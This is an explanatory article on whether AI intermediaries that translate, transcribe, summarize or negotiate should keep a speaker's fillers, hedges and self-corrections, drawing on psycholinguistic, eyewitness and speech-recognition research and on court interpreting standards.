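# When an AI Intermediary Should Keep or Remove a Speaker's Hesitations and Self-Corrections

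## What an AI intermediary relays and what spontaneous speech contains

An AI intermediary is a system that takes in one person's words and passes them to someone else. It may translate the words, write them down, shorten them or use them to bargain on somebody's behalf. Passing words on in any of these ways is a relay, and the person or system that receives the words and acts on them is the recipient. People who speak without a script hesitate, soften their claims and correct themselves, so an intermediary has to do something with all of that. Suppose a manager asks a warehouse worker when the courier left, and the worker answers:

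> "I, uh, I think he left at ten, no, sorry, about half past ten."

The sentence has fourteen words and an unusual amount going on in them.

| Words | Part of the sentence |
|---|---|
| "I … I" | repetition |
| "uh" | filled pause, a sound that fills a delay |
| "I think" | hedge, here on the speaker's certainty |
| "ten" (the first one) | withdrawn words |
| "no, sorry" | editing term, which announces the correction |
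| "about half past ten" | replacement |
| "about" | approximating word, a hedge on the time itself |

The repetition, the filled pause and the self-correction are disfluencies, meaning breaks in the flow of speech. The hedges are ordinary fluent words that careful writers also use.

If an AI intermediary relays every word of the answer to a dispatcher who was not in the room, the dispatcher learns that the worker first said ten, then put the departure at around half past ten, and is not certain of it. The dispatcher can't tell whether "ten" was a slip of the tongue or a sign of real doubt about the hour, but knows there is something to ask about.

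A partly cleaned relay might be "I think he left at about half past ten." The dispatcher still takes this as one person's rough estimate but doesn't know that another time came up.

The shortest relay is "He left at 10:30." This gives the dispatcher a time to the minute with no sign that it is someone's estimate, so the dispatcher could reasonably assume that it came from a clock or a log. If a camera then shows the van pulling out at 10:38, the dispatcher may conclude that the worker was wrong, even though what the worker actually said fits 10:38 well enough.

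### Hedges, false starts, corrections and retractions

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens or blurs a claim. According to *Hedging*, a survey of the concept from the European University Viadrina in Germany, the linguist George Lakoff introduced the term to linguistics in 1972 for words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy". His definition was broader than the usual one today because it included words such as "very" that strengthen a claim.

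Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to one another, later divided hedges into two kinds. Shields, such as "I think his feet were blue", show how committed the speaker is to the claim. Approximators, such as "his feet were sort of blue", change the claim itself. The worker's sentence has one of each. Removing "I think" would make the worker sound surer of the same estimate, but removing "about" would change the estimate itself, so that a departure at 10:38 would prove it false.

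The Viadrina survey supports a critic's view that the division holds only in theory. It also states that whether a word is a hedge depends on context. So nobody can compile a complete list of hedges for a program to look up.

A false start is a phrase that the speaker begins and abandons. The worker's answer has none, but *To 'errrr' is human* (Shriberg, 2001) gives the example "it's – I could get it where I work" from a recorded telephone call. In a self-correction, the speaker replaces some of their words within the same stretch of speech.

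The psycholinguist Willem Levelt divided self-corrections into parts in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983). The phonetician Elizabeth Shriberg later used much the same division in a doctoral thesis, *Preliminaries to a theory of speech disfluencies* (1994), which rests on more than 5,000 hand-annotated disfluencies in 250,000 words of American English. Shriberg's version has three regions and one boundary:

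- The reparandum is the stretch that the speaker will replace, here "ten".
- The interruption point is the moment when the fluent speech stops, here just after "ten".
- The editing phase runs from there until the speaker resumes. It can hold an editing term, a filled pause, a silence or nothing at all. Here it holds "no, sorry".
- The repair is the replacement, "about half past ten".

The same scheme covers the start of the sentence, where the first "I" is the reparandum, "uh" fills the editing phase and the second "I" is the repair. Deleting the reparandum and the editing phase in both places leaves "I think he left at about half past ten". Once someone has found the boundaries, cleaning up the wording is nearly mechanical.

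Removing the words a speaker has corrected can leave traces in the sound. Speakers often stress a replacement to contrast it with what it replaces, as in "*half past* ten", and that stress remains after the earlier "ten" is removed. Shriberg concludes that all three regions remain in the record of the conversation.

A listener also has to work out which words a self-correction replaces. Levelt analysed 959 self-repairs by 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots, a count that includes hesitations and repeats, in which nothing changes. In a quarter of the repairs, the speaker continued for at least a syllable past the problem before stopping. One speaker said "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue", adding two words after the wrong word, "left", before breaking off. Levelt found that the editing term (here "uh") and the first word of the replacement together almost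 always show how far back the correction reaches.

However, 42 percent of the repairs in Levelt's whole collection had no editing term. Speakers used one in 62 percent of the repairs that fixed an error, such as "straight on red, or sorry, straight on black", but in only 28 percent of those that sharpened wording that was already true, such as changing "a blue spot" to "a blue disc". Of the 20 uses of the Dutch word for "no", 17 introduced the correction of a wrong word. "Sorry", which Dutch speakers also use, showed the same tendency in a handful of cases.

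By that standard, the worker's "no, sorry" marks "ten" as a mistake. The replacement also adds "about", so the worker has both changed the hour and become less exact about it.

A retraction is the broader act of taking back something already said, with or without a replacement and possibly much later. The worker's self-correction is a retraction made within one sentence. If the worker came back after lunch and said "Forget what I told you about the courier", that would also be a retraction. It would contain no new time and no break in the flow of speech, so a program that looks for disfluencies would miss it.

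All these labels describe the surface form of a speaker's words, not why the speaker hesitated. Shriberg calls the reason difficult or impossible to determine, and Levelt says much the same of hesitations after which the speaker simply carries on.

### How often people speak this way

Shriberg found about 6 disfluencies per 100 words in two collections of American telephone talk: Switchboard, in which strangers chat about a set topic for ten minutes, and real calls to travel agents. Having a practical goal made little difference to the rate. A Switchboard call averages roughly 1,200 words, so it contains about seventy disfluencies, far more than either party is likely to remember. Nakatani and Hirschberg (1994) cite large-corpus studies that found self-corrections alone in about one utterance in ten, and a count of callers to a radio talk show, who produced one disfluency every 4.6 seconds.

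Disfluency rates varied widely, with some Switchboard speakers at about three times the mean. Fast talkers also tended to drop a phrase and start again, while slower ones tended to repeat a word until the next one came. Two people who are equally unsure can therefore show it quite differently in their speech.

People who planned air travel by speaking to a computer produced only about 0.8 disfluencies per 100 words. Part of the reason was that they pressed a button to talk, which let them plan the sentence first. Because of this, and because the recordings date from the early 1990s, the figure is a poor guide to how people address a voice assistant now. Nearly all of the difference from conversation between people came from filled pauses, repetitions and false starts. Speakers substituted words and made slips of articulation at roughly the same rate whether a person or a machine was listening.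 Someone who dictates to a device may therefore hesitate much less than in conversation but still correct words about as often.

### Four kinds of relay

How much a recipient loses when a hesitation disappears depends on what else the recipient has to go on.

Interpreting turns speech in one language into speech in another while the event is still under way. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) defines machine interpreting by its immediacy and its use in a live exchange. The output may come after each turn (consecutive) or while the speaker is still talking (simultaneous), and nobody revises it afterwards. The listener also hears the speaker's own voice, unless headphones block it. A dispatcher who doesn't know the worker's language can hear the drawn-out "uh" and the hurried "no, sorry", often sees the worker's face, and can ask a question immediately, but cannot match the hesitation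 to a particular word. When a current system cannot recognize speech with confidence, Fantinuoli writes, it typically gives its most probable guess with no sign of uncertainty. A smooth "half past ten" may therefore hide the worker's doubt or the system's uncertainty.

Transcription turns speech into text, normally in the same language. A verbatim transcript keeps the disfluencies, and a clean one leaves them out. The reader can't hear the speaker's voice in either, but can listen to the relevant part of the recording if one survives. However, the reader needs a reason to check, and a clean transcript may not provide one. For example, the line "I think he left at about half past ten" doesn't show that the speaker first said "ten" and then corrected it.

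A summary is usually all its reader sees, even when a transcript exists, because people ask for summaries to avoid reading transcripts. If a shift report lists "Courier left 10:30" beside "Gate opened 06:00", the reader can't tell that the gate time came from a sensor and the courier time from someone's memory.

The recipient is furthest from the speaker in delegated negotiation, where a software agent bargains on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. Suppose the warehouse and the courier firm each use an agent to settle a fee for late departure, and the warehouse's agent writes "Departure was at 10:30." The firm's agent does not receive the worker's words and may have no indication that a worker said anything. It can check the claim only against the firm's own records, if there are any. The warehouse can read the messages if its agent keeps a log, though perhaps only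 after the two agents have agreed on a fee.

In the other kinds of relay, the principal may be the speaker, the recipient, or neither. For example, a hospital that supplies an interpreting system for a doctor and a patient is the principal but takes no part in the conversation.

### How a relay is built

Most systems that relay speech follow one of two designs, and *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (Züfle, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) tested both. In a cascade, speech recognition software turns the audio into text. A language model then translates the text or, in other kinds of relay, summarizes it or drafts a message from it. If the recipient is listening, a synthetic voice reads out the result. The other design is a single model that works directly from the audio, either a network that only translates speech or a general language model that accepts sound as well as text.

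Hesitations can be lost at every step of a cascade. Plain text doesn't record pitch or the length of a pause, so speech recognition discards both even when it gets every word right. A speaker can also hesitate without adding a word. Shriberg describes stretches of speech in which a lengthened syllable is the only sign of hesitation, and a perfect transcript of these looks fluent.

The recognizer may also omit or incorrectly transcribe the "uh" or the repeated "I". One travel-planning system of the 1990s could transcribe a hesitant "to" as "two" and a hesitant "a" as "eight", which could be confusing in a sentence about departure times.

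Developers score recognizers by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The rate depends heavily on which reference they choose. If the recognizer turns the worker's answer into "I think he left at about half past ten", it makes no errors against a clean reference but has an error rate of 36 percent against a verbatim one, because it deleted five of the fourteen words. A recognizer that wrote down every word would make no errors against the verbatim reference but would have an error rate of 56 percent against the clean one, because it would add five words to a reference of nine.

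Züfle and colleagues used this dependence to see whether two speech recognizers keep disfluencies. On 80 Switchboard passages chosen for being rich in disfluencies, OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 20.3 percent against the disfluent transcript and 22.3 percent against the fluent one, while Canary had error rates of 15.7 and 25.0 percent. Both recognizers' output was closer to what people had said than to the tidied version, and Canary was clearly the more literal of the two.

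Any disfluencies left after speech recognition go to a language model trained mostly on cleaned text, and current speech translation systems tend to delete them. Partial deletion can be worse for the reader than complete deletion. A filter that removes "uh", "no" and "sorry" but misses the withdrawn word would leave "I think he left at ten, about half past ten", with two times and no sign of which one the worker meant. Simultaneous interpreting adds a timing problem, because the system starts translating a sentence before the speaker has finished it. It may already have said "ten" aloud in the other language when the speaker says "no, sorry". Finally, the synthetic voice has its own rhythm and intonation, which may not resemble the worker's.

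A single model that works from audio doesn't have to convert speech to plain text first, so it could, in principle, use the length of the "uh". Whether it does depends on its training, and developers have trained many speech translation models to produce fluent output from disfluent speech. The single model is also harder to inspect, because it may not produce an intermediate transcript. When a cascade turns the worker's answer into "He left at 10:30", an engineer can check that transcript to see whether the recognizer or the language model dropped "about".

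## Which hesitations, hedges and corrections carry meaning

If a model drops "about" from the worker's answer, that is an error because it changes what the worker claimed. It is less clear what the dispatcher loses if the model drops only the "uh". Psychologists disagree about what an "uh" is, and their experiments support some common beliefs about hesitation much better than others.

### Whether "uh" and "um" are words

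Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, proposed that "uh" and "um" are English words, interjections like "oh" and "well". In their account, speakers say "uh" to announce a delay they expect to be minor and "um" to announce one they expect to be major. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky had classed hesitations among the errors people make when using their knowledge of a language, and many later theories of speaking and listening left them out.

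"Uh" and "um" basically announce a delay. A listener works out anything further by asking why the speaker would announce one at that moment, so the same sound can serve opposite purposes. In one of the conversations studied, a woman at the end of an interview gave up her turn by saying "now I have to see the uh", and the interviewer finished the sentence for her. In another, a man who had been asked what rates he paid kept his turn with a long "um" and a long "uh" while he tried to remember.

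Their main evidence comes from 170,000 words of British conversation from the 1960s and 1970s, which included 3,904 fillers from people who didn't know they were being recorded. A further delay followed 61 percent of "um"s and 29 percent of "uh"s, and the silences after "um" were on average nearly three times as long as those after "uh." The pattern was similar in answering machine messages, where pauses followed 69 percent of "um"s and 33 percent of "uh"s. Nobody can interrupt an answering machine message, so speakers must have some reason for these sounds besides preventing interruptions.

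O'Connell and Kowal (2005) objected to Clark and Fox Tree's timings, which professional coders had judged by ear. They measured the sound directly in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. Most of Clinton's fillers had no silence after them, and the silences that did follow "uh" and "um" overlapped almost entirely in length. The linguist Mark Liberman then examined about 90,000 fillers from the Switchboard telephone calls in Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* (2014). Silence followed 74 percent of the "um"s and about half of the "uh"s, but the lengths of those silences had almost the same distribution after either word. On these figures, a listener who hears "um" rather than "uh" can expect a silence more often, but can infer almost nothing about how long it will last.

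Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, replied later that year that their critics had confused delay with silence. The filler is itself part of the delay, and "um" takes longer to say than "uh" (Liberman's own medians were 417 and 286 milliseconds). They also objected to pooling all silences, because a one-second gap is ordinary between clauses but suggests the speaker is having trouble when it falls in the middle of one. When they went back to the 19,200 silences in the British recordings and looked only at those inside clauses, they found that speakers had marked 4 percent of the shortest with "um" and 21 percent of the longest. For "uh", the figure rose from 4 to 10 percent. Between clauses, the use of either filler changed little with the length of the silence. This is a reasonable answer to Liberman's result, though nobody in the exchange ran the same analysis on Switchboard.

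Other critics questioned whether speakers intend hesitations as signals, more than they questioned the timing. Finlayson and Corley (2012) found that people were no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue and used the same mix of disfluencies in both, which would be surprising if disfluencies were messages to a partner. Corley and Stewart (2008) concluded that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitations but found little evidence that speakers produce them on purpose.

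Clark and Fox Tree argued that studies of listeners can't settle whether "uh" is a word or a symptom of difficulty, because listeners could respond the same way to either. They pointed instead to how people speak. Before "uh", speakers often pronounce "the" as "thee" and run the two together as "thee-yuh", which they could not do unless they had planned the "uh" before starting "the". This is good evidence that "uh" doesn't simply escape from a stalled speaker, but weaker evidence that the speaker means to communicate something, since people plan many movements that aren't messages. Kirjavainen et al. (2021) were still setting out the rival positions almost two decades after the original paper.

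### Intent and information

A relay doesn't need to wait for the dispute over intent to be settled, because a sound can carry information even if the speaker didn't make it to tell the listener something. It carries information if hearing it should change the listener's estimate of something else. Formally, a marker M is informative about a state S whenever P(S | M) differs from P(S).

A commenter on the Language Log post compared fillers with throat-clearing. People sometimes clear their throats as a signal to get attention, but when they do it only because they have a cold, listeners can still infer the cold. Similarly, even if "um" is only a symptom of a difficult search through memory, a listener can still infer that the search was difficult.

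The same discussion included an "um" that was clearly intentional. Another reader had typed in a chat message that driving lessons in China might be "more, um, intensive" than in America. People don't need to signal a pause when typing, so this "um" expressed tact or understatement by imitating someone searching for a polite word. Removing it would change the tone of the remark, and a translator can't distinguish it from an ordinary "um" using only a list of fillers to delete.

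If, on the other hand, Clark and Fox Tree are entirely right, the basic meaning of the worker's "uh" is that a short delay is starting. Someone listening to a live interpreter may need to know that, so as not to interrupt before the speaker has finished. Someone reading a transcript the next morning doesn't need to know about the delay, but might still want to know why the worker hesitated, and on either theory has to infer the reason. So for most written relays, the useful question is how well a hesitation predicts what a speaker knows.

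### Whether hesitation tracks knowledge

Smith and Clark (1993) asked 25 students 40 general-knowledge questions each, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. The right answers were single words, so a delay could not come from planning a complicated sentence. Clark and Fox Tree report that students took 2.23 seconds from the end of the question to the answer when they said nothing first, 2.65 seconds when they said "uh", and 8.83 seconds when they said "um". Before they found an answer, the students evidently had some idea of how long the search would take.

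Answers with an "uh" and answers with no filler differed by less than half a second. In this experiment, an "um" indicated a hard search, but an "uh" indicated very little. A relay that treats both as the same sign of doubt therefore loses information even if it deletes nothing. Wrong answers also contained more pauses, fillers and hedges than right ones.

Brennan and Williams (1995) found that listeners could judge how confident speakers felt about their answers from the kind of pause alone, whether "uh", "um" or silence. *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences* (2020) found that disfluencies also affected whether participants judged a sentence to be true, apparently because they were reasoning about how certain the speaker was. Fluent sentences with a rising, "uncertain" intonation had a similar effect, but a plain transcript loses that intonation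 even if it keeps every "um".

Listeners may not know that they use these cues. Robin Lickley and colleagues found that people generally can't say where the filled pauses were in a sentence they have just heard, and often don't report them at all (reviewed in Lau and Ferreira, 2005, *Lingering effects of disfluent material on comprehension of garden path sentences*). If an intermediary removes the cues, the recipient is unlikely to notice and ask for them.

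Hesitation affects what listeners believe, and the most detailed evidence on whether it should comes from research on witnesses. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, showed 56 Swedish speakers a film in which two people assault a third, then interviewed them immediately and again two weeks later. Coders working from verbatim transcripts marked 6,238 statements as correct and 2,050 as incorrect. Delays and hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" were the strongest predictors of error, and they predicted it in both interviews. But "uh" and similar sounds were more common in correct statements, whereas an earlier study from the same group had found them more often in incorrect ones.

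The evidence that an "uh" signals a mistake is mixed, but the evidence for hedges and long pauses has held up. This is a problem for ordinary verbatim transcription, which records each "uh" but often doesn't mark how long a silence lasted.

The researchers also scored effort for each detail separately because, as *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* explains, an honest witness usually gets some details right and others wrong. If a summary adds that "the witness seemed hesitant," that note is nearly useless, because the reader can't tell whether the witness hesitated over the attacker's coat or hair.

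Fluency is a poor guarantee of accuracy. Half of Gustafsson's witnesses wrote down their memories four times between the interviews, which made them more confident in incorrect memories. In an older experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, people who had seen possible answers beforehand gave those answers faster and with more confidence, whether the answers were right or wrong. A worker who has already told the story to three colleagues may sound sure only because they have repeated it.

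Speakers can also avoid hesitating by being less specific. A witness who has trouble recalling a "green sport jacket" may just say "jacket", quickly and correctly. Something similar could have happened with "about half past ten": the worker hesitated over the exact time, then spoke smoothly after settling for an approximate one. In that case, a relay that deletes "about" would have the worker fluently state an exact time they had just avoided giving.

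*Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* (Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues, 2025) found no link between the number of disfluencies and whether an answer was right. In the experiment, 50 participants thought aloud before answering 40 general-knowledge questions. The number of disfluencies was also unrelated to participants' predictions, made as soon as they saw each question, of whether they would recognize the answer. But the more disfluent an answer was, the less confident participants said they were afterwards. Thinking aloud probably adds hesitations that have nothing to do with memory, which may be why this experiment found no link with accuracy. Participants hesitated about as often whether or not they could see their listener, which slightly supports the symptom view.

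Together, the studies suggest that hesitation indicates fairly well how sure a speaker feels, but not reliably whether the speaker is right. This holds only on average. Shriberg found that some people hesitate at three times the usual rate, so a single "um" is hard to interpret without knowing the speaker. An intermediary therefore has no good basis for turning a hesitation into words. If the worker had said only "He left at, um, half past ten", changing this to "He may have left at half past ten" would attribute to the worker a doubt the worker never stated. Keeping the "um" lets the dispatcher judge what it means.

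### Corrections of fact and corrections of wording

Levelt separated repairs that fix an error from repairs that sharpen wording that was already true. What a recipient could learn from the withdrawn words depends on this difference. In two of the examples that Clark and Fox Tree collected, someone who acted on the first version would have been misled. A radio announcer gave the temperature as 72 degrees Celsius, then apologized and changed it to 17, and another speaker "went round to Jackie", then changed the name to Pam. Two other speakers withdrew no claim that a listener could have believed. One stumbled over the pronunciation of "religions", and the other began a sentence one way and finished it another.

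In the second pair, the recipient loses nothing if the relay deletes the withdrawn words. In the first pair, a relay that gives only Pam accurately reports the speaker's corrected position, but it omits that the speaker also had Jackie's name in mind. This doesn't matter in a casual story, but if the question is which patient received a visitor, someone may want to ask about it.

One reason to leave out withdrawn words is that listeners don't fully discard them. Lau and Ferreira tested this with sentences that tend to mislead at first hearing. In "The little girl selected for the role celebrated", most people first take "selected" as the main verb, as though the girl had selected something, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "celebrated". "Chosen" can't mislead in this way, because "the little girl chosen" can only mean that somebody chose her.

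The experimenters had speakers say an unambiguous verb and then replace it with an ambiguous one, as in "The little girl chosen, uh, selected for the role celebrated with her parents". Listeners were more likely to accept such sentences as grammatical when the withdrawn verb was unambiguous, so they had not completely deleted it. But in sentences where "selected" was the main verb, a withdrawn "chosen" pointed to the wrong structure and made listeners more likely to reject a grammatical sentence.

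Ferreira, Lau and Bailey call the process behind this "Overlay", in which the listener lays the new structure on top of the old one without clearing it away. Their experiments show that a word-for-word relay isn't neutral, because it passes on traces of the mistake and the work of repairing it to someone who might have needed only the result. The experiments measured judgments of grammar, so they don't show that a dispatcher who hears "ten, no, sorry, about half past ten" still half believes the time is ten o'clock.

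Brennan and Schober (2001) gave people spoken instructions to select coloured shapes. Listeners recovered more easily from "Move to the yel- purple square" than from the same instruction with "yellow" complete, and they made more errors the more of the wrong wording they heard. They were faster when an "uh" or "um" came between the mistake and the replacement. The filler may have warned them of a correction, or it may only have given them time. Either way, it helped them deal with a mistake they had heard, so it loses that use once a relay has removed the mistake.

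Editing terms also depend on the words around them. In an example from Lau and Ferreira, "I just saw Elvis, I mean, Graceland" is a correction, but "I just saw Elvis, Graceland" could be the start of a list. A relay that keeps the withdrawn word therefore has to keep the editing term too. Software also shouldn't treat every "sorry" as a correction. The man who couldn't remember his rates said he was sorry, then "I ought to know this", and then "I think it's about one fifty an hour". He was apologizing for his memory and had not yet given a figure to correct.

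Repetitions seem to be the easiest of these markers for a listener to process. Fox Tree (1995) found that people took longer to spot a target word after a speaker's revision than in fluent speech, but repetitions did not slow them. The intermediary could probably keep or remove the doubled "I" at the start of the worker's answer without the dispatcher noticing.

### What a hedge weakens

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) distinguished two kinds of hedge, which call for different evidence. In "about half past ten", "about" is part of the claim, so no experiment is needed to show that it matters. Experiments are needed to show whether "I think" tells a recipient anything, and the eyewitness results bear on this question. When Gustafsson's coders judged accuracy, they ignored words of degree such as "quite" and "somewhat" unless the coding sheet mentioned them. The study therefore supports keeping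 "I think" but provides little evidence on whether to keep "about".

Some hedges soften what the speaker is doing without changing the claim or how certain the speaker is of it. Suppose the manager asks the worker to stay until eight, and the worker answers, "Um, well, I think I need to get home." The worker is refusing, and "I think" softens the refusal without expressing doubt about needing to get home. The University of York's English Language Toolkit describes "um" and "well" as part of how people give the less welcome of two possible answers. Conversation analysts found this pattern in close study of individual exchanges and again in a large set of phone calls.

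An intermediary can make a polite refusal sound too blunt or too uncertain. If it reports "The worker refuses," it is accurate but much ruder than the worker was. If it reports "The worker may need to go home," it mistakes politeness for uncertainty and invites the manager to press the point. The words "I think" appear both in this answer and in the one about the courier, and only the preceding request shows whether they express politeness or uncertainty.

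"You know" and "I mean" are even harder to interpret. Fox Tree and Schrock (2002) describe proposals that these phrases show a speaker is anxious or uncertain, and also the opposite claim, that people say "you know" when they are certain and "sort of" or "I guess" when they are in doubt. Because of this disagreement, an intermediary shouldn't treat either phrase as a hedge by default.

### What a classifier loses when someone cleans the transcript

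Software that reads transcripts can also be used to test whether these markers are informative. In *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026) tested how well programs could identify each utterance's dialogue act after various kinds of cleaning. A dialogue act is the job an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking a question or giving a backchannel (the "uh-huh" a listener says to show attention).

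The study used three collections of English speech: Switchboard, recordings of research meetings, and scripted call-centre dialogues. Each had nine versions, including the original transcript. Four versions each made one change: removing punctuation, removing fillers, removing "like" and "well", or expanding colloquial forms. A "heavy" version was lowercase, with no punctuation or fillers and with colloquial forms expanded. Of the other three, one kept only letters and digits, one was lightly standardized, and one contained artificial recognition errors. The study trained six classifiers on the task, from a simple model based on word counts to small language models such as BERT and GPT-2.

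The classifiers were scored by Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each type of dialogue act, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of the classifier's labels that are right) and R is recall (the share of real cases it finds). In the main tests, the classifiers were trained and tested on the same version of the text, so a lower score means that the cleaning removed something useful rather than that the format was unfamiliar.

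Heavy cleaning lowered the score in all 75 comparisons between matched training runs of the five neural classifiers. Removing fillers alone lowered it in all 50 comparisons on the meetings and call-centre dialogues but had mixed effects on Switchboard, where BERT improved slightly. The averages for RoBERTa, one of the stronger classifiers, show how much the three collections differed.

| Collection | Original text | Fillers removed | Heavy cleaning |
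|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 0.449 | 0.447 | 0.393 |
| Meetings | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.485 |
| Call centre | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.698 |

On Switchboard, nearly all the damage came from removing something other than fillers. Punctuation is a likely cause. In a separate check with the word-count model, removing punctuation alone worsened the result by 0.036 on Switchboard and 0.078 on the meetings. Transcribers place commas and question marks partly according to pauses and intonation, so these marks preserve a little of the information in the audio. The call-centre transcripts had no punctuation, and heavy cleaning had nearly the same effect on them as removing fillers.

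The call-centre result also depended on which sounds the researchers counted as fillers. Their list of nine included "um", "uh" and "erm", but also "mhm", "uh-huh" and other sounds that can make up a listener's entire backchannel. Deleting them left 38 of the 50 backchannels in the call-centre data blank. The word-count classifier still found three quarters of the 16 backchannels in the test set, but its precision fell from 0.353 to 0.092, which means it labelled about 130 utterances as backchannels, up from about 34. Because Macro-F1 gives this tiny class one sixteenth of the total weight, the class accounts for more than a third of the drop in the classifier's overall score.

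When the researchers removed only "um", "uh" and "erm", the loss on the call-centre dialogues almost disappeared in the four neural classifiers that they could fairly compare. On the meetings, it remained in all six classifiers, at 0.015 to 0.039. Hesitation sounds therefore helped to classify talk in meetings, where people compete for turns. In the scripted calls, "fillers" had originally seemed useful mostly because removing them deleted whole replies.

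The shorter list also caused an error. Switchboard transcripts put spaces around the hyphen in "uh-huh", so the rule deleted the "uh" and left "huh", which sounds closer to puzzlement than agreement. A relay that treats the whole of "uh-huh" as a filler can make a worse error by deleting an answer, such as the worker's "Uh-huh" when the manager asks "Did he sign for it?"

The study shows that cleaned text carries less information about the structure of a conversation. It didn't test whether human readers misjudged a speaker's certainty, and its classifiers are far smaller than current language models, which might recover more from context. The result for the shorter list also comes from single training runs. For a relay, the study's most useful lesson is that "remove fillers" has no fixed meaning, so whoever gives that instruction should check the list of what will be removed.

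### Testing a marker by removing it

In most cases, an intermediary can tell whether a marker carries meaning by checking whether deleting only that marker changes what the speaker claims or how firmly they claim it. Deleting "about" turns the worker's estimate into a claim to the minute, and deleting "I think" commits the worker to the time more firmly than they did. Deleting "uh" doesn't change the claim or how firmly the worker makes it.

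The parts of a correction depend on one another, so an intermediary should be careful about which ones it deletes. Deleting "ten" together with "no, sorry" keeps the worker's final position intact, but deleting only "no, sorry" leaves two competing times. Deleting the replacement is worst, because it commits the worker to the time they took back. Removing a retraction that has no replacement, such as "Forget what I told you about the courier", is just as bad, because the earlier claim then stands again.

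The test detects only commitments, so it will allow an "um" to be deleted even if hearing it might have led the dispatcher to check a log. It also assesses one marker at a time, but six deletions that are each harmless can together make a halting answer sound confident. The table therefore lists the test result alongside what each marker may convey and how good the evidence is.

| Marker | What it may convey | Strength of the evidence | Does removing it change the commitment? |
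|---|---|---|---|
| "Uh" | A short delay, or an invitation to finish the sentence | Weak as a sign of error; eyewitness studies point both ways | No |
| "Um" | A longer delay, often a hard search for an answer | Good for answers to factual questions; disputed for conversation in general | No, but a possible sign of doubt disappears |
| Long silence before a detail | Effortful recall | Fairly strong for eyewitnesses | No, but a possible sign of error disappears |
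| Repeated word | Time to plan | Little sign that it affects listeners | No |
| "Um" or "well" before a refusal | Reluctance or tact | Good, from studies of recorded conversation | No, but the refusal sounds harsher |
| "You know", "I mean" | Certainty, uncertainty, politeness or a coming correction | Contradictory | Usually not, unless "I mean" marks a correction |
| "Uh-huh", "mhm" | Attention, or the answer yes | Strong that deleting them misleads a classifier | Yes, if it answers a question |
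| "About", "roughly" | A looser claim | Follows from the meaning of the words | Yes, the claim becomes more exact |
| "I think", "maybe" | Limited confidence, or politeness | Fairly strong as a sign of error in eyewitness statements | Yes when it limits confidence; no when it is only polite |
| Withdrawn error with its editing term | That the speaker had another answer in mind | Good that withdrawn words linger in comprehension; untested as a sign of doubt | No, if both go together |
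| Withdrawn wording that was already true | A search for a better phrase | Little reason to expect that a recipient needs it | No |
| Editing term alone | That the words before it no longer stand | Good; without it a correction can look like a list | Yes, if the withdrawn words remain |
| Retraction without a replacement | That an earlier claim no longer stands | Follows from the meaning of the words | Yes, the earlier claim comes back |

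## What court interpreters must keep and how jurors react to it

If the warehouse worker gave the same answer in Spanish in an American courtroom, the interpreter would have to keep the "uh" and the doubled "I" as well as the time. Leaving them out wouldn't change what the worker claims, but jurors decide whom to believe partly from how people talk, and they can't easily judge that in a language they don't understand. Some American courts have therefore written detailed rules about hesitations and self-corrections. Researchers have studied how well interpreters follow such rules and how mock jurors react when interpreters don't.

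### The rules and their exceptions

The Washington State Administrative Office of the Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) is a manual based on one court rule, which requires interpreters to give the closest natural equivalent of what someone said without adding, omitting or explaining anything. Certified court interpreters wrote the manual, and they explain the rule mostly through small examples.

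| What the speaker does | What the interpreter says | What the interpreter may not say |
|---|---|---|
| A witness says "I, I, I didn't see it" | The same, with the repetitions | "I didn't see it" |
| A witness answers "Uh-huh" | "Uh-huh" | "Yes" |
| A witness answers "No" | "No" | "No, Your Honor" |
| A witness answers "At seven", after earlier testimony that it was morning | "At seven" | "At seven a.m." |
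| A witness uses a single word for glasses | One English word | "Eyeglasses or spectacles" |
| A witness gets a date wrong | The wrong date | The right date |

Interpreters must keep every false start and self-correction, because these help the listener judge how certain the speaker is. This applies even when interpreters worry that the jury will blame them for a witness's stumble. They must also keep fillers, which in the manual include phrases such as "well", "to be honest" and "quite frankly", so that the jury can better assess the witness's credibility. If a witness speaks in fragments, the English should be just as fragmentary. An interpreter would therefore keep "ten", the apology and "about half past ten" in the worker's answer.

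The ban on additions matters just as much. An interpreter may not start an answer with "well" or add "I think" or "probably", since these would make a firm witness sound doubtful. Offering two translations of one word has the same effect. A jury that hears "eyeglasses or spectacles" may think the witness hesitated, when the witness confidently said one word and the interpreter couldn't choose a translation. If a word is ambiguous, as in languages that use one word for both foot and leg, the interpreter asks openly for clarification.

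Interpreters also make slips. They speak in the first person, as the witness, so anything they say sounds like testimony. An interpreter who misreads a note and says "ten, sorry, eleven" makes the witness seem unsure of the time. To prevent this, interpreters say "interpreter correction" before they fix a slip, so the record shows who made it. An interpreter who realizes much later that "clock" should have been "watch" has to tell the judge. Any intermediary that passes on a speaker's corrections must also label its own, or the recipient can't tell whose correction is whose.

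The Washington manual makes an exception for people who stutter. The interpreter should not imitate the stutter and can trust the others in the room to notice it. The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013), the model for the Washington manual, makes a narrower exception, under which interpreters "generally" should not imitate a stutter that has a physiological or psychological cause. It also recommends telling witnesses beforehand, when possible, that the interpreter will repeat everything exactly as they say it. Otherwise a nervous witness who hears "I, I, I" repeated in English might think the interpreter is mocking them.

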